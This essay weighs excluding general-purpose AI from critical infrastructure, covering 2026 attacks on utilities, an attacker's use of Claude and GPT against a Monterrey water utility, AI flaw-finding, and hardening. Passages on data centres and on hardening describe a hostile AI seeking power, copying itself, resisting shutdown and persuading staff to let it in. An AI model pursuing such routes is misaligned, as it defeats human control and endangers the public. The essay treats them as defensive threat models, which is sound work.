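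Attacks on infrastructure became more common in 2026. Hackers attacked more than 100 American water systems in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. They typically targeted controllers that utilities had connected to the internet directly through a cellular modem. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and that officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cites a *Telegraph* report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, which did not affect the country's wider supply.

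It is unclear how much AI contributed to the July attacks. In August five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against a widely used family of industrial controllers, and judged that this activity was mostly reconnaissance and preparation (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). On 30 November CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents, including some at infrastructure operators. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency found that these tools don't change attackers' methods but let them work faster and attack more organisations.

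None of these accounts suggests that the attackers needed an AI inside the utility. Hammer reviews official records in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* and concludes that every confirmed incident at an American water plant, pipeline or power facility came through something like a shared password or an open remote login. This is a commentator's summary, but it fits CISA's account of the July attacks. A ban on AI in control rooms would not have prevented any of these incidents.

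An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, shows more clearly what exclusion can and can't do. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into the utility's office network. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attacker had no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude identified one computer as a gateway to the plant and a valuable target, then tried and failed to guess its passwords. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that investigators found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant's equipment.

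AI can attack infrastructure without being installed in it. But the Monterrey attack stopped at a gateway that an AI agent with access to the plant would already have passed. Exclusion forces a hostile system to get through that barrier first, which gives the utility a chance to notice or stop it. The value of exclusion therefore depends on how good the barrier is. Models have improved a great deal since February, so an operator shouldn't assume that the next one will fail at the same point.

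Engineering knowledge has been another barrier. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) compares two attacks on Israeli targets. In one, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed a food company's compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. In the other, malware meant to sabotage water plants deleted itself because of a programming error, and its developers had never finished the part that would open a valve. An AI that can explain equipment and correct code would most help the less skilled attackers, who probably far outnumber the skilled ones.

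Exclusion might slow these attackers a little by keeping information about plants out of AI models. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky worry that industrial firms are entering their engineering problems into public models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the accumulated knowledge. That risk depends on whether developers train their models on what customers send, which business contracts often forbid. Ordinary theft may be a greater problem. In August attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities.

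### Using the same models for defence

A utility that bans frontier models could be at a disadvantage if attackers have them. John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, told MeriTalk that people working at human speed can't keep up with automated intrusions. Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

Project Glasswing provides the best evidence on what frontier models can do for defenders. Anthropic started it in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. In the first month, the organisations found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

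Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical in severity. The model was good at finding flaws but tended to exaggerate their severity.

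Repairs went much more slowly. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and a fix took two weeks on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, operators have less need for any particular frontier model, and attackers have more models to choose from.

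The shortage of people to make repairs is worse in infrastructure. A company can update a website in minutes, but an operator may have to wait months before it can stop a turbine and change its controller. Finding 200 more flaws in that controller does little good in the meantime, and it may do harm if attackers find the same flaws before the operator can install a fix.

Most of this work doesn't require AI in a live plant. The maker of a controller can give a model the code, write a fix and test it on spare equipment, all in its own office. The utility then installs an ordinary update. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, including some in power, water and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that many of them are suppliers whose code other organisations use. This arrangement gives a small waterworks safer equipment without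 requiring it to run or supervise an AI. If the model also writes the fix, though, the plant will contain some AI-written code, and engineers will have to test it with that in mind.

Detecting an intruder is harder from outside the plant, because it needs current data. A one-way link can send a copy of the plant's network traffic to an AI in the office, which alerts a person if the traffic looks suspicious. This is slower than Harmon wants. One compromise would be to let the AI cut the connection between the office and the plant, but not operate anything inside the plant. The worst it could do with that power is leave the plant without remote access, which is tolerable if staff can run the plant on site.

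Many useful defences need no AI. The five agencies' advice starts with listing the controllers, updating them and taking them off the internet. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic security requirements. Changing the factory password would probably protect these systems more than buying a frontier model would.

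A ban wide enough to stop suppliers from using AI to find flaws would be a mistake. In the invented example, exclusion lowered the total risk by 2.8 percentage points. If weaker defences then raised the remaining chance of an attack by people from 2.4% to more than 5.2%, the ban would make a catastrophe more likely.

### Data centres, cloud services and communications

Taken literally, a ban on general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure would shut down the AI companies, because frontier models run in data centres. The European Union's list of essential sectors includes digital infrastructure, which covers cloud services and data centres, and Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. Companies that carry or protect internet traffic also use the models. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems through Project Glasswing.

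A workable rule would distinguish between hosting a model and letting it run the data centre. The owner could keep general-purpose AI away from the controls of the pumps, breakers and backup generators, which are much like those of a waterworks. The owner could also refuse to give a model the administrator accounts that control other customers' machines. A hospital and an AI company could then use the same data centre without the company's model controlling the hospital's records.

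This boundary is much harder to maintain than the one around a pump. Cloud services consist almost entirely of software, so there is no point where commands pass from computers to the equipment they move. Engineers at cloud companies also use AI to write and check that software. Removing an AI's password would limit what it could do directly, but it would still influence the programs that decide who gets access.

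The boundary matters most when the risk comes from an AI that seeks power. Such an AI could threaten a town by controlling a chlorine pump, but a data centre might give it more computing power, room for copies of itself and a way to resist being switched off. A law that protected every waterworks but ignored data centres would therefore do little to reduce this risk.

A waterworks that bans AI could still depend on it indirectly. Thapa and colleagues count cloud providers as part of the AI supply chain, and note that a compromise there can affect otherwise unrelated organisations. If the utility keeps its maintenance records and staff phone system in a cloud that AI agents administer, one failure could make both unavailable. The utility would need local copies of the records and another way to reach its crews.

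### Alternatives to exclusion

Operators can replace general-purpose models with narrow ones and harden their equipment against hostile AI. Governments can limit the development of dangerous systems. These approaches address different dangers, so a country could combine several of them.

| Approach | Accidents caused by installed AI | Attacks from outside | An AI seeking power | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
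| Exclusion | Removes nearly all | Leaves most open | Slows it | Future benefits of general-purpose AI |
| Narrow AI only | Makes them easier to prevent | Leaves most open | Slows it | A separate model for each job |
| Hardening | Limits the damage | Makes them harder | Makes it harder | Years of work at thousands of sites |
| Development limits | Leaves those from current AI | Keeps stronger models from attackers | Could prevent stronger systems | Government control of chips and research |

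The best argument for narrow AI is that it keeps many of the benefits and is far easier to test. But an operator needs a separate model, with its own data and upkeep, for each job. Narrow models are also little help in an unanticipated emergency, and they can cause accidents too.

#### Hardening infrastructure against hostile AI

Hardening would help even if the hostile AI belonged to someone else. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a RAND report on defending against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They hypothesise that defences based on these limits could block or delay an attack and give people a better chance of noticing it, but they don't claim that the defences would be perfect.

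In their example, Alice and Bob try to keep a message secret from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger encryption. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a secret string of random bits as long as the message and used only once.

To send a message bit *m*, Alice combines it with a key bit *k* and transmits *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. Because *k* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, *c* is too, whatever *m* was. AIvan therefore learns nothing about *m* from seeing *c*, and greater intelligence would not help.

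One-time pads would be surprisingly practical for one plant. If 1,000 sensors each send four bytes a second, they need about 126 gigabytes of key a year, which fits on a memory stick. However, somebody has to deliver the key and keep it secret. For a pump, it is also more important to prevent forged commands than to stop people reading real ones. There are equally strong methods for detecting forgeries, but they don't help if the attacker controls the computer that sends the genuine commands.

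Most encryption has a weaker foundation, because it relies on mathematical problems that nobody has found a quick way to solve. AI is making that reliance less safe. On 2 December the National Security Agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But Nolan's *'This isn't over'* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, expects AI to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure.

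This is a particular problem for utilities because a controller bought today could still be running in 20 years. The NSA warned that the signatures a device uses to check its built-in software may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. If attackers learned to forge the manufacturer's signature, the controller would accept their software as a genuine update.

A hostile AI could also try to persuade people to let it in. Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider persuasion an uncertain method that risks detection, and suggest requiring several people to approve important actions. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one employee. If three must agree and their mistakes are independent, its chance of persuading all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if there is a 5% chance that one forged emergency message fools all three, and the rest of each person's 20% comes from independent mistakes,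 the AI's chance is about 5.4%, nearly seven times as high. To keep their mistakes independent, the employees would need separate sources of information as well as separate passwords.

Hardening's main weakness is that it depends on thousands of operators doing the work. Many of the measures in RAND's example already exist, and human attackers have sometimes got around similar ones, as when Stuxnet reached an isolated network. RAND's hypothesis is also untested. If AI improves faster than utilities can replace their equipment, the defences will arrive too late. Even so, hardening is worthwhile under almost any forecast, because it also protects against human hackers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar national strategy, which would make the United States more resilient without restricting the pace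 of AI progress.

#### Limits on development

Keeping powerful AI out of a power station doesn't stop someone from using it to attack the station. Limiting AI development could, because attackers can't use a model that doesn't exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. If this worked, operators could use today's models with much less fear that far more capable models would replace them.

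Most of the plans reviewed in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) would control the advanced chips that developers need, since chips are physical objects made in a few dozen factories. The paper rates 35 possible measures by how ready the technology is. By its ratings, 15 face no technological obstacle, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Another 12 need significant work, and 8, such as chips that reliably report their own location, lack even a working prototype.

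They also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide stop to the production of new AI chips. Rival countries could check compliance relatively easily, because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile. But a stop on new chips does nothing about existing ones, whose number grows every year. Limits on development also come too late for models that are already dangerous. Barnett and colleagues note that governments would then have to control how people run them, and that this may be impossible once the models have spread.

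The main drawback is a large increase in government power. Some of the measures would track leading researchers or monitor their computers, and a few might extend to home computers. Countries would also give up whatever benefits more capable AI would have brought, including better defences. Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous systems after their release would be even more intrusive.

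Enforcement is another problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They also propose chip controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre used to train AI could also disable hospital and payment systems hosted in the same building, so governments that relied on such threats would have a good reason to house those systems separately.

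### What operators would give up

Operators would lose fairly little today by excluding general-purpose AI from operational technology, because many of the best-measured benefits come from narrow systems. They could still use software like Google's data-centre cooling system and Vodafone's energy saver for 5G radios, as well as planning agents like Duke Energy's, which work on studies rather than live equipment.

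There is much less evidence of benefits in the control room. Emerson's two success stories and the faster recoveries in a simulated chemical plant don't show that these tools reduce blackouts or make water safer. The lack of evidence is partly due to how new the tools are, and doesn't mean they have no value.

Banks would lose more, because their essential work is processing the kind of information that language models handle well. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A bank that kept frontier models away from payments would lose this kind of help, unless it could let them flag suspicious transfers without being able to send money.

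How much benefit a society should give up by excluding AI depends on the size of the danger. Suppose ordinary power cuts cost a region $1 billion a year, and general-purpose AI in its control rooms would reduce that by 5%, or $50 million. If the disaster to be avoided would cost $20 billion, exclusion is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points. If better models could prevent 20% of the cost of power cuts, exclusion would have to lower the chance by more than one percentage point. More capable models would probably also be more dangerous if they failed or turned hostile, so operators can't assume that a decision to exclude or admit AI will still be right five years later.
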